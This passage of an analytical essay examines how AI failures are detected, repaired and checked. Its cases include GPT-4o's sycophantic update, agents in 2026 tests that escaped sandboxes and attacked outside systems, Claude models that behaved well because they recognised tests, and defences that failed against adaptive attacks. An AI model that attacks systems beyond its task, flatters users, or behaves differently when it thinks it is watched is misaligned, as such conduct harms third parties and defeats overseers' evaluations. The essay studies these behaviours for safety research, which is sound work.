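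No course had taught the participants a procedure for handling failures. Apart from heat maps, they hardly used the debugging tools that researchers publish, and they lacked efficient ways to test a hypothesis. Some gaps in their knowledge also affected detection. Inexperienced participants didn't look for misleading cues because they didn't know that a network could rely on the wrong features or how to identify those features. Three quarters of the others discussed searching for hidden failures only when the interviewers prompted them. General knowledge of how networks fail therefore helped people decide what to look for, even before they could explain a particular failure.

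The participants described what they would do but could not run anything, so the study may understate how often they test their ideas at work. It also covered only image classifiers.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI had far more resources than these practitioners, but it too acted before diagnosing the problem. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

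OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations of the update generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

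OpenAI combines several signals into the reward it uses in reinforcement learning. The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that together these changes weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Suppose the total reward is

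R = (1 − w) · (primary score) + w · (score on new signals)

A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the new ones, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives the new signals a weight of 0.2, the frank reply wins 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises that weight to 0.4, the flattering reply wins 0.72 to 0.68, a problem that testing each change separately would not reveal.

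If correct, OpenAI's explanation would show that it understood the cause, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could explain the behavior.

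OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing which explanation was right, because the rollback removed all the changes at once, along with any improvements they had brought. Knowing the cause mattered more for the next update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was revising how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction gets heavy weight, which does address the proposed cause. Most of the later commitments concerned detection, such as adding tests for sycophancy and letting testers' impressions block a release.

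OpenAI already knew what behaviour it wanted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company's published guidelines for models had a whole section against sycophancy. But OpenAI had not worked out what behaviour its combined rewards would produce.

### Bugs that engineers could trace

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. A few months later Anthropic published a postmortem of failures in ordinary software, and its engineers could establish much more about the causes. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), users began complaining in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse. The complaints at first looked like normal variation, but an investigation the company started in late August found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

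The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The second was a configuration error that occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. Engineers removed both causes by correcting the routing rule and undoing the configuration change.

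The third bug took longer to find because an earlier patch had hidden it. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to mismatched precision between steps of the calculation, some of which used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for example, round to the same 16-bit number but differ in 32 bits, so two steps can rank different tokens highest.

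In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the system processed together and even on whether debugging tools were on.

The engineers' first explanation was correct but incomplete, and the repair based on it exposed users to another failure. They still isolated the new fault by writing a short program that reproduced it on Google's AI chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They then switched to an exact method and began working with the developers of the faulty software on a fix. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, so they rolled back the change there as a precaution, much as OpenAI had done with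 GPT-4o.

Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints revealed the failures, and tracing their causes made lasting repairs possible. This fits the thesis well, but the bugs were in conventional code, not a network's weights.

### Agents that reached real systems

The incidents of 2026 were harder to trace. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then audited 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found that Claude models had also entered outside organisations' systems. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that some of these breaches dated from April.

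Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three cases from that audit and a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The wider search found no other cases as serious. Anthropic could find the incidents without explaining the models' behaviour, but it needed complete records and a reason to search them, and OpenAI's incident provided that reason.

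All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The error doesn't explain why the models attacked outside systems once they could reach them. To explain that, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

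The incident that the UK AI Security Institute detected in July shows why the difference matters. The institute had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, access to the internet, so an accidental connection cannot explain what the model did there. Preventing accidental connections would therefore leave part of the problem unfixed.

Anthropic's account of the two problems describes behaviour without identifying which training data or rewards produced it, so it falls short of cause-level understanding. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, so it had detected the tendencies before it disclosed these incidents but had not repaired them well enough to prevent harm.

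In the January incident, Anthropic's evidence included the model's written reasoning and its answers to later questions. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the system it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried to leave the task eight times but had no way to, and then attacked an outsider's machine. The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of the passages in its written reasoning. When Anthropic later questioned it about the machine, it described the machine as built for the exercise in 79% of its answers and as a real machine that was part of the exercise in the other 21%.

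This is useful evidence about the circumstances, though a model's later answers may not reveal what drove its actions. One of Anthropic's new rules for outside testers does address the trigger by requiring them to check whether a task is impossible. Anthropic also said that many of the behaviours in the January incident had changed considerably as its training evolved. Training may have fixed some of the problem, but it is unclear from that remark which change helped.

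OpenAI had another incident in September, when a research model gained limited internet access during training through a configuration error. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second model monitoring the one in training detected the access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. As with Anthropic's tests, the configuration error explains how the model reached the internet but not why it tried to.

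### How much did the companies change training?

The companies responded with containment, monitoring and changes to training. Containment limits what a model can reach, often by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour early enough to stop it. Of the three, only changes to training can alter what the model tends to do.

The table compares four sets of measures from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

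| Response | Containment | Monitoring | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Isolate untrusted code, restrict networks, reduce access rights | Check activations at every token, aim to alert staff within 30 minutes | Keep the largest planned run on hold while smaller ones test behaviour and safeguards |
| Anthropic, August | Strengthen sandboxes, block outgoing traffic by default, have outside testers work offline | Detect and block attempts to escape or reach the internet | Make changes to the models |
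| OpenAI, September (proposed guidelines) | Use models in training to look for gaps in sandboxes | Watch agents live, keep tamper-proof records | Stop rewarding hacks, clean the data, penalise attempts to exploit tests |
| OpenAI, November | Train the most advanced models without live internet access | Monitor most internal and external uses | Require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour |

Most of the specific measures are containment or monitoring. OpenAI's August response included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, but a pause alone does not change what a model learns. Many other training and testing jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

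The new monitoring uses classifiers that read the models' internal activations and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Like Anthropic's jailbreak probe, the classifiers don't require anyone to know why the model misbehaves.

The September guidelines contain the most specific changes to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents them as early steps towards safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk. OpenAI proposes to avoid rewarding models for reward hacking, so that training does not reinforce misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* supports this approach in general but does not establish that rewarded hacks caused the Hugging Face incident. To show that they did, OpenAI would have to retrain a similar model without those rewards and find that it behaved better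 in the same situation.

Containment also becomes less useful as a model moves from research to release. A model can train offline, but employees and customers want agents that can use websites, email and company files. OpenAI therefore plans to rely more on alignment, and on controls built into the surrounding system, as models gain more outside access. Rolling back to an earlier model may not help either. OpenAI could restore an earlier, less sycophantic GPT-4o, but Anthropic's incidents involved several generations of models.

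### What the responses can and can't reveal

Companies choose what to disclose, so they may know more about the causes than they have published. They may also leave out changes to training that competitors could copy, or prefer to blame a configuration error because it sounds easier to fix. Undetected incidents don't appear in their disclosures. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic had found its breaches because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread such attacks are.

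The number of measures is also a poor guide to effort, since one change to the rewards may take more work than ten changes to a network's settings. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's security work significantly delayed research.

It makes sense to restrict a model first even when developers know the cause. If OpenAI had known exactly which rewards led its agents to break into Hugging Face, it would still have needed to contain them while it trained a replacement. The order of its responses is therefore weak evidence of how well it understood the failure. Its explanation in November, four months after the incident, is better evidence. OpenAI wrote that it relied heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

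## How can anyone tell that a repair has worked?

A company that retrains a model after an incident has to decide whether to trust the new version. It can test that version many times and count the failures. If there are none, the failure rate is probably low, but how low the company can conclude it is depends on the number of tests, and the result holds only for inputs like the ones it tried.

### What clean tests support

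The chance that n independent tests all miss a failure with rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean tests:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a repaired model passes n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be close to one in 1,000, which would mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody had during a trial.

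The rule assumes the tests are independent and have the same mix of inputs as real use. Retesting the cases that prompted the repair doesn't count, because the developer has already fitted the model to them. If the mix changes after release, the old tests are a poor guide to the new failure rate. Attackers cause the largest change, because they choose the inputs. A strangely worded jailbreak might not occur once in a billion ordinary conversations but work every time an attacker uses it.

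Developers also rarely run a fixed number of tests. They keep looking at the results and decide whether to continue, and anyone who stops as soon as the results look good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed a procedure that allows for this. It puts a limit on the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Imagine a gambler with $1 who bets that this chance is below u. Each session multiplies the gambler's money by

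1 + λ(u − x)

x is 1 if the session shows a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the chance of a new kind of failure is u or higher, the gambler cannot expect to profit and has at most a 5% probability of ever reaching $20. So once the money reaches $20, the developer can stop testing and be 95% confident that the chance is below u. With u = 0.1 and λ = 1, reaching $20 takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, close to the 30 that the 3/n rule gives. The full procedure averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

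Real tests take much longer, because new kinds of failure keep appearing. Li and colleagues tried the procedure on records of people working with AI coding agents. The records contained 538 kinds of failure, and the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. When an AI judge labeled most of the sessions, only 896 needed a reliable label, but the total rose to 8,943.

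The procedure can correct for a difference between testing and use if the developer knows how large it is. For example, if coding questions make up 40% of the tests but only 20% of real use, a new failure on a coding question counts as half a failure. If the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one session to the next, no procedure works, because past sessions give no information about future ones.

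Researchers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that each query would produce a harmful answer. The highest p in a set of queries usually increases with the size of the set, and they found that −log(−log p) for that worst query rises by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the highest p is 1.1% among 100 queries and 3.6% among 1,000. The forecast for 100,000 queries is then about 16%. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The researchers assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt.

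Reusing real conversations is one way to make tests resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off each ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Forecasts for this and two earlier models were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same, though they were usually better for misbehaviour whose rate changed substantially.

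The largest forecasting error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The main problem was the software around the model, not the conversations, because it differed between the test and the real product. Without that difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A simulation can also be too small to include rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

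### Defences that only looked strong

Researchers who defend image classifiers against adversarial examples have often believed in repairs that did not work. To test a defence, they search for a damaging change to an image by following the slopes of the loss. Some defences make the slopes useless, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no slope. The measured robust accuracy then goes up because the search fails, which, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, does not mean that there are fewer damaging changes.

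*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named the problem and examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Used alone, four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%. Adversarial training, which did not rely on obfuscated gradients, had 47%. RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%, so years of stronger attacks have changed its result very little.

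Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that testers can check without knowing what a network's neurons do. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it entirely, so if an unlimited attack fails, something is wrong with the attack. An attack with many steps should also do at least as well as one with a single step, and random guessing should not find damaging changes that a gradient-based search misses.

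Researchers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. By 2020 nearly all new defences had been tested this way. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences. The developers of almost all 13 had tried adaptive attacks, but researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have defeated all 13. For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and code, worked out why the original tests might have missed a weakness, and built an attack to exploit it.

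One of the 13 defences keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then make the network's output jump, so the slopes no longer carry useful information. On RobustBench, one network with this defence has a robust accuracy of 18.50% against AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. Other attacks reduce that to 7.40%. Another defence, published at a major computer vision conference in 2019, classifies 89.16% of normal images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.28%. Four published defences on the leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2%.

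It now looks as though adaptive attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they can't be. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) claims to automate only part of the process, using a program that assembles attacks from existing techniques. Across 24 defences, the program did clearly better than AutoAttack on 10, finding 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples, and about as well or better on the rest.

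These cases support the thesis about checking, but they also count partly against it, because defeating a defence means finding a failure, so understanding helped with detection too. However, the testers needed to understand only the defence and how the original tests worked, and did not have to settle why networks are vulnerable in the first place. Finding a failure is also easier than showing that a repair works. Trial and error can produce one successful attack, which is enough to show that a defence has failed, but the developer has to show that no attack can succeed, which requires explaining why every attack would fail.

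Language models are even harder to check. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that people were still finding better attacks on them than automated searches did. Researchers also often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack may fool the judge too. In the extreme case, a developer could use the same judge to filter the product's answers. The product would then get a perfect safety score however many harmful answers the judge missed, because the filter would block every answer the judge labels harmful.

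### When a model recognises the test

A model can also pass a safety test because it realises that it is being tested. Anthropic had to consider this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model, describes a test with 100 invented situations that tempted a model to act unethically, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11% of the situations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in none.

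By the 3/n rule, finding no failures in 100 prompts would put the failure rate below 3%. But more than 80% of the model's answers mentioned that the situation seemed to be a test. Training might have improved the model's behavior, or the model might have behaved well only because it took the prompts for a test.

To find out, the researchers weakened the model's recognition of tests. They chose 14 directions in its activations that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as talking with a user. Subtracting the activations for the second prompt from those for the first gave the direction. They then steered the model by subtracting one of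 the 14 directions from its activations at every token.

With each direction, the model mentioned tests less often. With some, misaligned actions also returned, at rates of up to 8% or 9%, though the rate for most directions was between 0% and 5%. When the researchers steered against ten random features as a control, the model took no misaligned actions, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model.

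| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions | With awareness weakened | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting situations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The 8% to 9% figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the steering to make its effects as visible as possible, so it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions combined test recognition with ethical behaviour, so that steering weakened both. The steering may have impaired the model's reasoning too. In one case, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should.

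Researchers disagree about how much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was real. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the approach of Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, concludes that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic draws the milder conclusion that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Even when steering weakened this awareness, the model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more under the same steering, which suggests that later training had also improved the model in other ways. The blogger Zvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved even on tests that it could not have told apart from real use. Anthropic's conclusion fits the evidence better, because the steering had little or no effect in two of the three tests.

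The check needed very little understanding of how the model worked internally. The researchers could suspect the problem from the model's written answers. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said that the field's long effort to explain networks almost completely had been useless here. But the researchers did need a hypothesis about why the failures had disappeared, and access to the activations to test it. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that the model no longer had the problem.

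More realistic tests can avoid some of this difficulty without access to a model's internals. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones. However, few ordinary conversations give a model the chance to destroy evidence, so developers still have to invent the most dangerous situations, and the results are sometimes unusable. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, which included scenarios about blackmail and murder. In an explanation quoted by Willison, the company said that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour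 in real situations.

### What a proof can guarantee

A proof can cover every case of a certain kind, including those nobody has tried. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to an image won't change a classifier's answer. One method is randomised smoothing, which Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position* as usable with almost any network. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer.

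Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of s, and a share p of the noisy copies get the most common answer. If an attacker moves the original image by a distance d, all the noisy copies move too. But the possible noisy copies of the two images overlap, so the share cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. The answer keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, so it cannot change within the radius

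R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. In a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.74, so the guarantee would not cover all the attacks that RobustBench allows.

The developer has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the 3/n rule applies again. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. An attacker cannot invalidate the rule here, because the developer's software generates the noise. The formula uses only the network's answers, so for this narrow kind of claim, the developer can check a repair without understanding why the network fails.

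The guarantee reduces accuracy. For a given p, more noise gives a larger radius, but it also hides details the classifier needs. The many copies also require extra computation. Other methods calculate the range of values each neuron could take under every allowed change, which requires even more computation and limits the network's design.

RobustBench lists one network with a proof of robustness, a small network from 2020. When each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, the proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and the network still classifies 32.64% correctly under the best known attacks. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of normal images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the leaderboard's top network. The top network's measured robust accuracy is also much higher, but it is unproven and could fall if someone invents a better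 attack.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates of this kind do not yet make a system secure. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, but that answer may be wrong, for example because an attacker had already altered the image. A useless classifier that gives every image the same answer could certify all of them. Certificates based on pixel distance also usually don't cover changes such as rotating the image, and an attacker who can see a certificate learns where not to search. The proofs do protect a correct answer from an attacker who stays within the radius, but the danger is that users will assume the whole system is safe.

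In mathematics, people can check a proof without understanding it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take a person about 590 days. The Lean community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The people who checked it had to trust the checking program and confirm that the theorem it had checked was the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not have to follow the argument.

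Nobody can yet write a comparable statement for "the model behaves well". A developer could try "for every input x, the output f(x) is not harmful", but would have to define "harmful" for any text in any context. Rando and colleagues argue that this lack of formal definitions leaves little hope of principled defences for language models. If the developer used a second model to define harm, a proof would show only that the second model never classifies an output as harmful. Progress has been slow even on the well-defined problem of small changes to images. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that two kinds of attack on six models that handle images and text had success rates of 22% to 100%.

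Developers can state some narrower claims formally, for example that a sandbox never sends data to an outside address. A proof of that would be useful even if nobody understood the model inside. But the proof would hold only if staff had set up the sandbox correctly, and in several of the 2026 incidents a configuration error connected the models to the internet.

### Safety cases

Developers who cannot prove that a model is safe can still use a safety case to explain why they believe it is. A safety case starts from the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use, breaks that conclusion into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. OpenAI's September guidelines were a step towards this kind of argument.

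A test score alone would make a poor safety case. Suppose a developer argues that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely misbehaves, citing its clean result on 100 tempting situations. The argument also assumes at least that those situations resemble the ones the model will meet in use, and that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. The steering experiment is evidence against the second assumption, so the developer would have to weaken the conclusion or find better evidence, perhaps from replayed conversations. A reader who saw only the score, without the written argument, might never notice that the conclusion depended on this assumption.

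A safety case can still be wrong, just as the explanation for batch normalisation sounded convincing but was false. A safety case is more useful if each of its reasons leads to a prediction that someone outside the company can test. For example, if a repair removed the cause of a failure, as the developer claims, the model should also behave well in new situations where that cause would previously have produced the failure.

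Some safety cases require more understanding of the model than others. A developer can argue that a model in a sealed sandbox could do little harm even if it misbehaved, which requires good reasons to trust the sandbox but hardly any knowledge of the model. That argument no longer works once the model can send email and change files for its users. The developer then needs a reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations, and a count of past successes does not provide one.

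## Would losing human understanding hurt repair and checking more than detection?

Developers will find it harder to justify trusting a model in untested situations if AI agents built it and nobody at the company understands how. Agents already do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks launching one, and 25% of coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users.

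Part of the rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

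### How people could stop understanding

In the mildest case, people could still understand a system but no longer look at it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also reports that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* that OpenAI researchers ask colleagues for debugging help less often and that one team has closed its staffed support sessions.

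People who stop examining models themselves may eventually lose the ability to do so. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging among developers learning a new programming library. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, that relying on AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it. A company could then end up with models that only AI systems understand.

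Agents might also find a design by trying thousands of variants, and perhaps no person or AI system could explain why it works.

### One fault in three situations

An invented example shows what each situation would change. A company has AI agents design a cheaper language model for its office assistant. The model blends everything it reads into a memory M of fixed size. When it reads a token that contributes v, the memory becomes

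M ← 0.999 · M + v

Each token's contribution therefore shrinks by 0.1% with every token that follows. After 1,000 tokens, 37% of it is left, and after 5,000 only 0.7%. Some weeks after launch, users complain that the assistant has deleted files they told it to keep. Testers find that it starts to ignore instructions after about 3,000 tokens, when 5% of their contribution is left. Neither the users nor the testers need to know about the factor of 0.999, so the company detects the failure equally fast in all three situations.

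Suppose the engineers could understand the design but don't examine it. An agent suggests that the software repeat the user's instructions every 2,000 tokens. The complaints stop, the assistant passes thousands of tests with new instructions, and the engineers approve the change. The change is only a patch, because everything else the assistant read early in a session still fades. Months later the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice because it has lost a warning from an email it read that morning. An engineer who had read the one line of code could have predicted this, and could have asked for a memory in which important entries keep a factor of 1, as in an LSTM.

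If the design is so complicated that only AI systems can follow it, an agent can still tell the engineers that old information fades, and how fast. They can't check its reasoning, but they can test its claim by retraining the model with a factor of 0.9995. If the agent is right, the retrained model should start to ignore instructions after about 6,000 tokens instead of 3,000. If it does, the engineers have good reason to choose the lasting repair and to test early warnings as well as early instructions. They still depend on the agent to mention any other weakness in the design.

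If nobody understands the design, perhaps because the fading comes from millions of learned weights rather than one factor, the company can still repeat the instructions or go back to its old model. But it doesn't know what else to test, so it has to try many kinds of early information or wait for the next complaint.

### The argument for an asymmetry

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

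1. People can find visible failures by trying things and looking at the results.
2. Choosing a repair that lasts requires knowing the cause.
3. Trusting a repair requires an account of where the failure could return.
4. So if people stopped understanding AI systems, they would get worse at repairing visible failures, and at checking the repairs, more than at finding them.

Past failures mostly support the premise that people can find failures without understanding them. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples without being able to explain them, ordinary users found jailbreaks, and ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery. But explanations sometimes made the search much faster, as with glitch tokens and Wei and colleagues' jailbreaks. Without understanding, people would still find visible failures, but some of them later.

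The premise about lasting repairs is too strong. Adversarial training works without an agreed explanation, Qiu and colleagues found their repair for attention sinks by search, and batch normalisation came from a false theory. The record better supports the weaker premise that knowing the cause narrows the search for a repair. Knowing the cause narrows the search most when the cause is a design choice that somebody can change, as with vanishing gradients. The fault in the office assistant's memory is of this kind, and faults in AI-designed architectures often would be too.

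The premise about trust has the best support. Knowing the shortcut helped Idrissi and colleagues tell which repairs had worked. Without a theory about the original training data, testers would probably not have found the misbehaviour left in Dubiński and colleagues' retrained models. The premise does not apply to claims exact enough for a machine-checked proof.

With the weaker premise about repair, the conclusion still holds for visible failures, but more firmly for checking than for repairing.

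### An experiment with planted faults

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the argument directly in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* They planted faults that can occur when a company moves an image model to a new system, such as reversed colour channels or filters stored back to front. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times on small sets of images, but it could not retrain the model or see the original. In most runs it did not know whether there was a fault. It had to name any fault and undo it by editing the weights. A repair counted if it restored at least 80% of the lost score.

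In 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound ones alone. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, 8 of the 25 where it was partly correct, and none of the 13 where it was wrong. This doesn't prove that a correct diagnosis led to the repair, since simple faults are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

Another comparison is stronger evidence. Some image models store statistics of their normal activations, and the researchers supplied such statistics for one model that doesn't. Using them, a simple script flagged all 12 faulty versions of that model, but also one of three sound ones. Three scripts that attempted repairs with the same statistics fixed none of the 12, while the agent fixed 8. The script could detect a fault without identifying its cause, but repairing the model required knowing the cause.

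A script can do well if its author already knows the cause. After the main experiments, Li and colleagues wrote a script for the kinds of fault they had planted, and it repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with the agent's 33. They then planted five new kinds of fault, deliberately choosing ones the script didn't cover. The script repaired 4 of 15 models and the agent repaired all 15. Given that choice of faults, the result is not evidence that scripts are inferior, but it does show that either the script's author has to know the cause in advance or the agent has to work it out.

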